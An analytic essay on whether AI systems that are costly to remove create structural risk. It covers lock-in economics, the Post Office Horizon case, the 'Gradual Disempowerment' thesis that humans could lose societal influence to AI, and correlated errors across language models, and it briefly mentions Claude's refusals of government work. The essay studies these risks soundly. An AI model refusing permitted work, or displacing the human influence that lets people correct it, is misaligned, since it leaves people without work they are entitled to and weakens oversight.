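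1. Overseers correct a system's mistakes partly by removing the system or credibly threatening to.
2. Removal cost protects any fault that does less damage than removal would cost.
3. The cost builds up through many decisions that are each reasonable, and part of it falls on people who did not make them.
4. Systems that are hard to remove accumulate, whether or not they are good.

If all four are true, a society that uses AI widely will come to depend on systems whose faults nobody has enough reason to correct, although nobody chose that outcome. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) make a similar case about public bodies in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*. They treat an AI system as an agent to which officials delegate work. As a government cuts the staff who used to do that work, taking it back becomes harder, even if the system does badly or the public objects.

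### Removal as a means of correction

Removing a faulty system ends its mistakes, and the threat of removal gives the supplier a reason to repair it. Suppose the triage assistant and its best rival are equally good until the assistant develops a fault that costs the hospital 30,000 dollars a year. The supplier could repair it for 10,000. If moving to the rival costs 4,000, the hospital can threaten to leave, and a supplier that expects to earn more than 10,000 from the contract will make the repair. If moving costs 80,000, the threat isn't credible over two years, because the fault would cost the hospital only 60,000, and a supplier that knows this can ignore the complaint.

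The hospital could still pay for the repair itself, and would gain at any price up to 60,000. The removal cost would then change only who pays for the repair. But the hospital can only pay to repair faults it has found, while a supplier that fears losing customers also has a reason to look for faults that nobody has reported.

Overseers have other ways to correct a system besides removing it. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to a declining product or organisation by leaving, which he called exit, or by staying and pressing for improvement, which he called voice. The hospital can ask for retraining, rewrite the assistant's instructions, stop using it for children, or have a nurse check its answers. Anthropic and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention dealt with Claude's refusals in this way.

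Hirschman even thought that easy exit could weaken voice. His example was Nigeria's railway, which kept performing badly although customers could send their goods by lorry, because those who would have complained most had already left. A hospital that can change products in an afternoon may likewise not bother to report what was wrong with the old one.

But Hirschman also thought that complaints carry more weight when they come from customers who could leave. And some of the hospital's other options are partial removals. If it stops using the assistant for children, nurses need another way to sort them, and the hospital has to pay to introduce one. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, only the supplier can change its weights.

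Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reasonably argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing work to AI does not by itself permanently disempower people, because they may keep effective decision rights, options for replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A high removal cost takes away the replacement options and makes the decision rights harder to use, but it does not abolish those rights. It therefore removes only part of the protection against permanent disempowerment.

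### Faults smaller than the removal cost

The premise about small faults follows from the rule for replacing a system. A hospital with a removal cost of 80,000 and a two-year horizon will tolerate any fault that costs less than 40,000 a year, if the assistant and its rival are otherwise equal. The limit applies to all the faults together. Three faults that each cost 15,000 a year add up to 45,000, so the hospital should switch. But if three departments each report one fault, and the director judges each report separately, the hospital will keep the assistant.

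Economists raise the strong objection that retraining eighty nurses takes time and money, so a hospital that avoids it may be making the best choice available. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence, the influence of past choices on present outcomes.

| Degree | What it means | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
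| First | An early choice still has effects, but nobody is worse off for it. | The hospital still uses product A. Product B would have served it equally well. |
| Second | A choice turns out badly, though it was sensible given what people knew. | The hospital bought the best product. A rival that nobody foresaw overtook it, and moving now costs more than it gains. |
| Third | People knew enough to do better, and could have, but did not. | Sixteen hospitals would all gain by moving together, even after paying to organise the move, but nobody organises it. |

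Liebowitz and Margolis regard only the third degree as an economic failure. They expect it to be rare, because whoever arranges the better outcome can usually profit from it. Oliver Williamson proposed a similar test, called remediableness, in *The Mechanisms of Governance* (1996). He presumes that an existing arrangement is efficient unless someone can describe a better, feasible one and implement it at a net gain. By this test, it is unfair to criticise the hospital for doing worse than it could if switching were free.

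The objection is right about many individual renewals, but an efficient choice can still leave the person who makes it exposed to danger. A family may sensibly stay in a house on a flood plain because moving would cost more than the damage they expect, but that doesn't make the house any less likely to flood. The argument about removal cost concerns this kind of exposure.

Removal cost also depends on earlier choices, some of which were remediable. The hospital gave up 245,000 dollars over seven years, and if its director could have foreseen how the rival and the removal cost would grow, much of that loss belongs to the third degree. The same is true of the loss to a buyer that could have secured the right to export its data at little expense but did not ask.

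### Separate decisions and costs for other people

Suppose ten departments in the hospital each connect their own software to the triage assistant. Each connection is worth 5,000 dollars to the department after the cost of building it, and adds 8,000 to the removal cost, which the hospital would pay from its central budget. Every department gains by connecting, and together they gain 50,000 and raise the removal cost by 80,000. The hospital comes out 50,000 ahead if it never replaces the assistant and 30,000 behind if it does, so on average the connections lose money if the chance of replacement is above 62.5%.

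No department has a reason to make that calculation. If one careful department head refused to connect, the removal cost would still rise by 72,000. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work suggests that this is the sign of a structural risk.

Other losses fall on people outside the hospital. Suppose a fault in the assistant costs the hospital 15,000 a year in complaints and repeat visits, and costs patients 50,000 in lost earnings and worse health. The total is 65,000 a year, well above the 40,000 at which replacement becomes worthwhile, but the hospital counts only its own 15,000 and renews. A hospital that stops teaching nurses to sort patients unaided also leaves neighbouring hospitals with fewer nurses with that skill to hire if they want to stop using their own assistants.

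Early success can hide this build-up. Wuttke and colleagues call the pattern "failure by success" and tested public reactions to it in a UK survey experiment. Participants read descriptions of tax administration, welfare benefits or bail decisions handled by either people or AI. Descriptions that stressed AI's efficiency raised trust in government but lowered participants' sense of control. Descriptions that highlighted problems such as irreversible dependence sharply lowered both. The experiment measured reactions to short texts, so it is evidence that people dislike irreversible dependence once someone points it out, but it did not measure how often governments become dependent in this way.

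Suppliers competing for a contract may offer discounts that compensate buyers in advance for the cost of removal. On this view, buyers pay less at first and more later, and those who foresee this have no complaint.

This objection works for overcharging, but much less well for mistakes. The discount goes to the hospital, not to patients, and it doesn't lower the removal cost, so a hospital that received 120,000 at the start has just as little power to get a fault repaired in year four. Competition can also only make the supplier give back what it expects to gain. A supplier that expects to collect a higher fee can return that money beforehand as a discount, but a fault that sends patients to the wrong queue may earn the supplier nothing to give back.

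### Why hard-to-remove systems accumulate

Suppose organisations use 1,000 each of two types of AI system, and the two types are equally good. Every year, organisations remove 30% of the first type, because it is easy to remove, and 5% of the second, because it is hard to remove. After five years, 168 systems of the first type are left (1,000 × 0.7⁵) and 774 of the second (1,000 × 0.95⁵). The hard-to-remove type now makes up 82% of the remaining systems, even though it is no better than the other.

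In practice organisations replace most of what they remove. If every removed system is replaced and new buyers choose the two types equally often, the hard-to-remove type makes up 72% of all systems after five years and approaches 86% in the long run. It can build up even when buyers prefer the other type. In the long run, the number of systems of each type is proportional to its share of new buyers divided by its yearly removal rate. If s is the share of new buyers who choose the hard-to-remove type, this gives s/0.05 for that type and (1 − s)/0.30 for the easy type. If only a quarter of new buyers choose the hard-to-remove type, it still makes up two thirds of the total. To keep it below half, more than six in seven new buyers would have to avoid it.

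The example assumes that removal rates are unrelated to merit. Real organisations are more likely to remove bad systems than good ones, and if that effect is strong, the systems that remain will tend to be good. A hard-to-remove system may also disappear because its supplier withdraws it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4-32k, even if the customer wants to keep it. So hard-to-remove systems tend to accumulate, but how strongly depends on removal rates that nobody has measured for AI systems. The same thing can happen within one organisation. If a hospital reviews its software every year and drops whatever is easy to drop, the systems left after ten reviews will include most of those that were hard to remove.

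### The risk while the system is still the best

None of the four premises requires the system to have fallen behind. Suppose two hospitals each have an assistant worth $100,000 a year, and the best rival is worth $80,000 a year. Switching would cost the first hospital $4,000 and the second $80,000. Both keep their assistants because they are better than the rival. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that a fault will appear next year and cost each hospital $50,000 a year for two years.

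If the fault appears, the first hospital moves to the rival. Over two years it loses 20,000 a year in merit and pays 4,000 once, a total of 44,000. The second hospital would lose 120,000 by moving, so it stays and loses 100,000, which is 56,000 more than the first. At a 10% chance of the fault, its expected extra loss is 5,600. The second hospital has this expected loss even while its assistant performs best on every test.

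The danger therefore comes from how hard the system is to remove, and it exists before the hospital has any reason to remove it. People who say the risk lies in keeping a system because of its removal cost are describing a later stage, when the danger has begun to do damage. A regulator who waited for that stage would act only after the integrations and retraining had made removal expensive. But a much better system may justify a small chance of a fault, so a high removal cost is not always a reason to reject a system.

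### Depending on a kind master

Philip Pettit makes a well-known argument in political philosophy that reaches a similar conclusion about people. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked, even if he never does, and the slave has to hope he stays kind. Pettit calls exposure to such power "domination".

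An organisation that relies on an excellent system it cannot practically replace is in a similar position with its supplier, who could raise the fee, change the model or withdraw it. Emil Michael made this kind of complaint about Claude because he feared what Anthropic might one day refuse.

The analogy fails in a few places. In Pettit's account, only an agent, someone with a will of their own, can dominate. A triage assistant that turns a nurse's note into a number hardly has a will, although the case may be less clear for AI agents that plan and act over long periods. If the hospital owned its software outright and no supplier could alter it, the removal cost might be just as high, but the hospital would not be in anyone's power, and a fault in the software would be more like a fault in the building.

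Unlike a slave, a hospital can also usually pay to leave. This is a difference of degree, and Frank Lovett, in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), measures dependence on a relationship by the cost of leaving it. The more serious difference is that Pettit was concerned with people's standing. Someone who must flatter a master loses something even if the master never harms them. A hospital has no such dignity, so only the likelihood and size of the harm should matter in its case. Critics of Pettit such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think probability is what matters for people too.

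Pettit's argument applies better to the people a system is used to judge, who often have no say in whether it stays. It also supports a remedy besides cheap removal, because he holds that power stops being domination when laws and institutions force whoever holds it to respect the interests of those it affects. A contract that barred the supplier from changing the model without consent would reduce the supplier's domination of the hospital, even if leaving remained expensive.

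### Protections that are meant to be hard to remove

Some institutions make removal hard on purpose. US federal judges keep their posts during good behaviour, and Congress can remove them only by impeachment. Alexander Hamilton defended this in *Federalist No. 78* (1788), arguing that judges who needed reappointment would try to please whoever reappointed them. Civil-service laws stop a new government from dismissing officials for their politics. A safety interlock cuts the power to a machine when someone opens its guard, and engineers make it hard to bypass because workers in a hurry would otherwise do so. If being hard to remove is a structural risk, these protections seem to be structural risks too.

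Protections for judges and officials carry some of the same risk. A bad judge can stay for decades, and procedures that protect officials from political dismissal can also protect bad work. Societies accept this because easy removal would be worse. Easy removal can also be a structural risk when the people who can remove a safeguard are the people it restrains. In the Uber crash, engineers under commercial pressure could switch off the emergency brake, and a brake that was harder to disable might have saved the victim's life.

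Unlike protected tenure, most removal costs in AI apply whatever the reason for removal. A civil-service law makes it harder to dismiss someone for their politics but still lets managers dismiss them for misconduct. The hospital would have to pay to retrain eighty nurses whether its reason for dropping its assistant was good or bad. Officials with protected tenure can also be corrected without being removed, as when a higher court overturns a judge's decision. An interlock has one narrow job, which engineers can test thoroughly, whereas a language model that does many jobs can fail in ways that nobody thought to test.

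The premise that a high removal cost is dangerous because it hinders correction therefore holds only when the cost obstructs the people responsible for correcting a system and there is no other way to correct it. A hospital could prevent individual doctors from switching off software that checks their drug doses, while letting its safety committee easily replace that software with a better product.

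### Horizon before and after the 2019 judgment

The UK's Post Office has used Horizon, a sales and accounting system run by Fujitsu, since 1999. Horizon is a well-documented case of a faulty system that stayed in place and did great harm, though it is not an AI system. Prosecutors wrongly charged more than 900 subpostmasters, the people who run branches, after Horizon falsely showed money missing, according to the BBC's *Post Office Horizon IT contract extended for another year*. A public inquiry has linked the software to 13 suicides. By 30 September 2026, more than 14,000 people had received about £1.73 billion in redress, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

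For most of this time the Post Office defended Horizon as reliable. In 2015 it was still telling subpostmasters, MPs and journalists that the system had no bugs, Computer Weekly reports. The High Court rejected that defence in December 2019, in *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd (No 6: Horizon Issues)*. According to the Post Office's *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment*, the court found that the version in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust" and that its successor, in use until 2017, was only slightly better. It also found that both carried a material risk of creating false shortfalls in branch accounts.

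Subpostmasters had little ability to challenge Horizon's figures. The software had no function for recording a dispute, so someone who disagreed with a figure had to telephone a helpline while the figure stayed in the accounts. Fujitsu could alter a branch's data without the subpostmaster's knowledge. Subpostmasters could stop using Horizon only by giving up their branch.

Removal cost does not explain all of this. By its own account, the Post Office was keeping Horizon in those years because it worked. It could have prevented the prosecutions without removing Horizon, by accepting that the software might have caused the shortfalls and by not treating its figures as proof. Perhaps the expense of replacing Horizon made managers reluctant to look for faults. In 2015, the year of those denials, the Post Office began a project to replace Fujitsu with IBM, but returned to Fujitsu when the work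 became complicated, according to Computer Weekly's *Eradicating Fujitsu and Horizon from the Post Office, step by step*. This is consistent with managers having been reluctant, but does not prove it. The public inquiry's final report may contain more about their motives, but it had not appeared by the time of a November 2026 police update, which Rowe covered in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*.

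The judge also found that the version in use by 2019 was far more robust than earlier ones. The Post Office's *Note on Potential Appeal of Horizon Judgment* (2019) lists this as the one positive finding in a case the Post Office had otherwise almost entirely lost. Part of the improvement came from about 2017, when the Post Office found bugs in live use, fixed them and improved its monitoring. The Post Office could therefore correct the system without removing it, as Hirschman's distinction would suggest, but it did so some 17 years late, after subpostmasters had taken it to court.

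Since the judgment, it has been much clearer that the Post Office keeps Horizon because of the cost of removing it. The Post Office says that it wants to leave Fujitsu and Horizon as soon as possible, so it would presumably replace the system if removal were free. It tried to move to a new cloud provider but ran into problems that it "could not economically and technically overcome", and it gave this as its reason for one £16 million extension, according to the BBC's *Post Office paid Fujitsu £95m to extend Horizon*. The budget for an in-house replacement, New Branch IT, rose from £180 million to £1.1 billion, and government reviewers rated the project "currently unachievable", as Computer Weekly's *Can the Post Office project to replace Horizon be rescued* reports. The Post Office confirmed in May 2025 that it had dropped the project, according to TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of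 in-house NBIT system*.

In November 2025 the Post Office extended Fujitsu's contract again, to March 2027, for £41 million. The notice, *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025), is almost a list of removal costs. It describes a complex platform that combines five systems and is written in outdated versions of programming languages. Changing contractor would disrupt services, create problems in moving data, and mean paying for two systems at once. Similar products exist, but none would meet all the Post Office's needs without a lot of further development. The notice calls some of these expenses "sunk costs", but they are future costs and should count in the decision to keep or replace the system. The Post Office also had a reason to stress the difficulty, because procurement law let it extend the contract without competition only if changing contractor was impractical.

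The notice also shows how reasonable steps can add up. The law limits each such change to half of the contract's original value, and this £41 million change is about 4.8% of the original £847 million. With earlier changes and price adjustments, the contract's total value is now £2,479 million, nearly three times the original. A government spokesperson told the BBC that the continued use of Horizon indicated past under-investment, which suggests an earlier and cheaper exit might have been possible.

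The worst harm therefore came before the period when Horizon was most clearly kept because of its removal cost. The wrongful prosecutions ran from 1999 to 2015, while the Post Office was defending the system's merit. The known harm since 2019 is mostly financial, plus any distress subpostmasters feel at having to use the software that ruined their colleagues. Horizon is good evidence that an organisation can spend years failing to remove a system it no longer wants, but weaker evidence that removal cost caused the scandal.

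The Post Office has begun replacing Horizon, but the change has not yet reached branches. In May 2026 it chose Accenture to take over running Horizon from Fujitsu and OneView Commerce to supply new sales software, according to LBC's *Post Office names Fujitsu’s replacements to run scandal-hit Horizon system*. By August it had signed contracts with all its suppliers, including a third company, Escher. It was still working out the timetable and planned to introduce the new software in phases, according to the Post Office's *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme*. Paul Anastassi, the Post Office's chief technology officer, had told Computer Weekly early in the year that Fujitsu would be gone by summer 2027 and all of Horizon by 2030.

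Anastassi's description of the work helps explain the dates. Horizon has more than 80 components, which extend into the Post Office's finance system, and Fujitsu manages only about half of them. The Post Office has separated the new sales software from the systems behind it so that it can introduce one without the other. It also plans to buy standard products for routine functions, partly to avoid being locked in again.

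## Whether a system kept on merit can also be a structural risk

Under the structural risk claim, keeping an AI system is dangerous in this way only when it is kept because it is too hard to remove. A system that is the best available but hard to remove already exposes its users to later faults, so a fair test of "only" must use a system that is both the best available and easy to remove.

The hospital that can switch products for 4,000 dollars has a triage assistant worth 100,000 dollars a year, and the best rival is worth 80,000. A serious fault in the assistant would therefore not last once the hospital found it.

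Smaller faults can last, because the hospital has no reason to switch to the rival while the assistant remains better. A defender of the claim can answer that the hospital is still better off, since an assistant with a fault that costs 15,000 is worth 85,000, which is more than the rival. The hospital would also gain 30,000 over two years by switching if a competitor offered an equally good assistant without the fault. A removal cost of 80,000 would have outweighed that gain and kept the hospital from switching.

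This argument works for one organisation that judges a system by how well it serves the organisation's own purposes. It is weaker when organisations compete with each other, when a system harms people who have no say in whether it stays, or when many organisations choose the same system.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over society even if no AI system ever tried to seize it. According to the paper, economies, cultures and states serve people's interests fairly well today because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they depend on people's work, which gives people influence even when nobody consults them. If AI does that work better than people, both kinds of influence weaken.

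In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies produce what people want largely because people earn money by working. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and workers moved to more complex ones. AI could outperform people at nearly all mental work, which might leave workers with no other tasks to move to. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to those that did not.

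Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. Once AI systems create and pass on much of a culture's content, a harmful idea could keep spreading no matter how much it hurt people.

Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, which gives them a reason to educate people and listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that lives on taxes from AI profits to states that live on oil revenue and have less reason to listen to their citizens. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders, but a government with automated forces would have less need to worry about that.

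These changes can speed each other up. Companies can spend their AI profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. If the government instead taxes those profits and pays everyone an income, citizens come to rely on the government for money when it no longer needs their taxes.

Organisations could take each of these steps on merit. An employer that could rehire its old staff tomorrow at no cost might still prefer the AI system. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably have to compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. If such teams are more efficient, they could win even if their work reflects distorted values.

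### When nobody can afford to withdraw alone

A defender of the claim can reply that this is still irremovability, but at the level of society. Any company could remove its AI system, but a company that did so alone might go out of business. Countries have a similar problem. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries limit AI, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence.

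Put this way, the reply counts forgone merit as a removal cost. Suppose ten companies compete, and each is worth 90,000 dollars a year when all of them use AI. If one goes back to human staff while the other nine keep AI, it is worth 60,000 dollars a year. The loss of 30,000 dollars recurs every year, so it should count as forgone merit. If it counted as a removal cost, every very useful technology would be irremovable by definition.

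Treating the ten companies as one decision-maker would avoid this mistake in the reply. Suppose each company would be worth 100,000 if none of them used AI, because much of each company's gain from AI comes from taking the others' customers, and because workers who lose their jobs buy less. Together, the companies would gain 100,000 a year by going back to people. But a company that kept AI while the others gave it up would be worth 120,000, so they need a binding agreement. If negotiating one costs 400,000 and the companies look two years ahead, the gain of 200,000 doesn't cover it. The group then keeps AI because of the cost of removing it. Since AI is not the best option for the group, the calculation includes no forgone merit.

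This version of the reply depends on the agreement being cheap to maintain. If each company has to spend 12,000 a year checking that the others aren't cheating, giving up AI leaves it with 88,000, and using AI is the best option even for the group. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a blog post mostly critical of the thesis, suggests why such checks could be difficult between countries. One country's AI might have to inspect the training data and code of another country's AI to confirm that it will keep a promise, and the other country may not allow this. Each new model could also require a new inspection, so the cost would recur.

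The reply also fails if AI makes everyone better off for now. If each company is worth 110,000 with AI and 100,000 without it, nobody wants an agreement. Kulveit and colleagues describe such a future, in which the economy grows and people live well but have less and less say in decisions. The defender can still point out that people may be able to reverse the change later. Sienicki and Sienicki call disempowerment permanent only once people have no realistic way to restore their influence. The danger is then that the removal cost rises over time, making the change harder to reverse.

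An AI system can also be hard to remove when switching would cost little. Imagine a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies and could cheaply rehire human officials. It has no reason to do so, because the AI system serves its purposes better, and by that standard it is keeping the system on merit. Citizens may want the human officials back but no longer have the influence to make it happen.

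A commenter on *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* argues that corrigibility would solve the problem. A corrigible AI system lets people correct it or switch it off, which helps keep it easy to remove, but an off switch is of little use to a company that would lose a third of its value by using it. In a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, argues that competition can produce a race to the bottom even if everyone's AI is perfectly aligned with its user.

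### Criticisms of the thesis

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that everyone would lose power. If AI does all the work, the income goes to the people who own the AI systems and other capital, so the author expects power to concentrate in a few hands. He sees little reason for the leaders of a few countries and companies to compete so fiercely that they lose control too, if their AI systems do what they want. He guesses that all of humanity losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

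In the comments, Kulveit or a co-author replies that ownership can become a formality. British officials still collect customs duties in the king's name, but the king no longer has much say in how the government spends them. Another commenter objects that British kings lost their power through rebellion and bloodshed, not through a subtle process.

Even if the post is right, it doesn't justify the word "only". A few owners could keep AI systems because those systems served them extremely well, while everyone else lost influence.

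*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises the thesis for assuming a largely passive public. The feedback loops in the thesis all make matters worse, and it covers little about resistance or differences between countries. Workers have resisted new technology, as when English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and American screenwriters demanded protection from AI in 2023. Jedlička also thinks the European Union, with its stronger social protections, may absorb job losses better than other places.

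Resistance matters because a strike or a law can bind many companies at once, so none has to withdraw alone. But Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could help governments predict and suppress protest. Jedlička's criticism is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, but it could still be a serious risk.

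### When a system serves its users by harming others

Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to find grounds for rejecting claims. The system saves the insurer 500,000 dollars a year by rejecting valid claims, and costs policyholders 800,000, including the debts they run up and the treatment they delay. The insurer could switch the system off in an afternoon, but keeps it because nothing else serves its purposes as well.

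Cheap removal can even make the harm worse. Suppose a new product would save the insurer another 30,000 a year by rejecting more valid claims. It would save 60,000 over two years, so an insurer planning over that period would adopt it if switching cost 4,000 but not if switching cost 80,000. The higher cost would protect policyholders from the additional rejections.

The risk is structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, because a kinder manager might not reduce it. An insurer that paid every valid claim would have to charge higher premiums than its competitors. Kulveit and colleagues note that markets have no built-in ethical limits, and that AI may weaken an informal limit. Harmful industries now have to find competent people willing to work for them, but they could easily hire AI workers instead.

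*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) describes a case from Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*. One employer after another rejected Kyle Behm's job applications, and he eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm. The employers may have been quite satisfied with it, but it seemed to mark him down for a mental health condition.

The best reply is that the law should make users pay for the harm they cause. If the insurer had to compensate policyholders for the full 800,000 dollars, the system would cost it 300,000 dollars a year more than it saved, and the insurer would switch it off. Cheap removal would then be an advantage, because if removal cost 2 million dollars, an insurer with a two-year horizon would keep the system and go on paying compensation.

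This is a good remedy, but the harm can still last for years, even when removing the system would cost nothing. Someone outside the insurer has to notice the harm and act, and policyholders may never learn why the insurer rejected their claims. The defender could instead count harm to others against a system's merit and say that the insurer's system was never the best. But then the defender's claim would cover only systems that are best for everyone they affect, and organisations rarely test for that.

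### When many users choose the same system

Behm's employers had all chosen the same algorithm, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that monoculture can lead to worse decisions overall even if the algorithm is more accurate than each user's alternative and never breaks down.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the available candidate it ranks highest. If both use the algorithm, the firm that goes second gets the candidate the algorithm ranked second. If it used its own evaluator instead, it would have an independent ranking that might correct the algorithm's mistakes.

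Suppose two hospitals choose from three doctors, who would be worth $100,000, $50,000 and $0 a year to either hospital. Rankings follow the Mallows model, in which each pair of doctors in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for the human evaluators and by 0.46 for the algorithm. The evaluators put the best doctor first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm does so 59.8% of the time. The table shows what one hospital can expect to gain.

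| This hospital's choice | Other hospital uses its evaluator | Other hospital uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Its own evaluator** | 62,100 | 61,400 |
| **The algorithm** | 63,800 | 61,800 |

Each hospital gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other does. But when both use it, each gets 61,800 instead of the 62,100 it would get if both used their evaluators. Either could go back to its evaluator for free, but neither has a reason to.

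The general proof begins with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the evaluators. If a firm's competitor uses the algorithm, the firm prefers its own evaluator, because an independent opinion is useful. As the algorithm improves, the firm eventually does equally well with either one against that competitor. At that point, a firm using its evaluator would do better if its competitor also used one, because a less accurate competitor leaves better candidates behind. Both firms are therefore better off when both use evaluators than when both use the algorithm. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate than this, both firms prefer it, but they are still worse off than if both used evaluators.

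The proof needs two assumptions. One is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second choice. The other is that a firm hiring second does better when the competitor hiring first uses a less accurate ranking.

The loss in the example is less than half a percent, and it arises only if the algorithm puts the best doctor first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. If the algorithm is more accurate than that, both hospitals gain by using it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a bound on the loss in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model and concludes that monoculture "is not that bad". The defender can also treat the loss as a coordination problem, because the two hospitals would do better if they agreed to use their evaluators.

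Hedden and Raghavan reject the common objection that monoculture shuts more people out of work. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will not get one, whether the employers use one algorithm or many. They accept that many independent algorithms can use more information than one, but a single algorithm that combined them could do at least as well, though it is unclear whether anyone could build it.

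Their argument about jobs doesn't apply to triage, because the number of patients hospitals misjudge isn't fixed. Suppose each triage product misses 10% of patients with a certain emergency, and patients sent home by one hospital go to another. If the two hospitals use different products with independent errors, 1% of these patients are missed twice. If they use the same product and it makes the same mistake each time, 10% are missed twice.

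### How often different models make the same errors

Buying different products helps only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

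Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, a study of 38 models on ten benchmarks. Pairs of models averaged about 0.14 on a scale of shared failure where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. They also compared the structure of the models' writing by testing how well a compression program could exploit patterns shared by two models' texts. The pairs that wrote most alike scored 0.167 for shared failure, and the least alike scored 0.086. Choosing dissimilar models may therefore reduce shared failures without eliminating them. The scores also rise when the same questions are hard for both models, so they measure more than a shared tendency to choose particular wrong answers.

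The overlap can be much larger on specialised subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer. The combined algorithm that Hedden and Raghavan describe would need a better method than simple voting.

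Making a system easy to remove helps less when its rivals make the same errors. A hospital that drops its assistant because of a fault may move to a rival with the same fault. Comparing products may not reveal the fault either. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading other models overrates those less accurate than itself, because it marks the mistakes it shares with them as correct. A model's confidence is also an unreliable warning. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models were often confident in the wrong answers they shared, though there were too few such answers to rule out chance as the reason for the overlap. To find a shared fault, the hospital would have to check the assistant's suggestions against what happened to its patients.

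Avoiding monoculture can also reduce accuracy. In a hiring simulation, Kim and colleagues found that firms hired the best candidates when each used one of the newest models, even though those models shared more errors than randomly chosen ones. Among the setups that used language models, firms did worst when they all used the same one. Markets may also correct some of the convergence. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a freight market in which AI agents at first made extremely similar choices. Whether the similarity lasted depended on the market's institutions, as prices, capacities and ratings responded to the agents' choices.

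If hospitals discover a fault their assistants share, they can all switch quickly, provided the assistants are easy to remove and an alternative without the fault is available. Switching can't undo the harm already done. If one hospital's assistant fails, neighbouring hospitals can take some of its patients, but not if their own assistants have failed on the same day.

### The version of the claim that survives

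The claim that only systems that are costly to remove pose structural risks is too strong, but a narrower claim about lasting faults is more defensible. Suppose the people who decide whether to keep a system know that a fault has made it worse for their purposes than an available alternative. Apart from habit and legal duties, the fault will last only if leaving the system is costly, either for one organisation or for a group that would have to leave together.

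This version accounts for the part of gradual disempowerment in which people would rather go back but cannot coordinate to do so. It also explains why some shared failures continue after people discover them, but it does not cover the harm done before discovery or the faults that every alternative shares.

The narrower claim does not answer the challenge about harm to others. The insurer knows what its system does, could remove it for free, and profits by keeping it. A government that no longer needed its citizens could be in the same position. Making removal cheaper would not help the policyholders or the citizens unless the insurer or the government also had a reason to remove the system.
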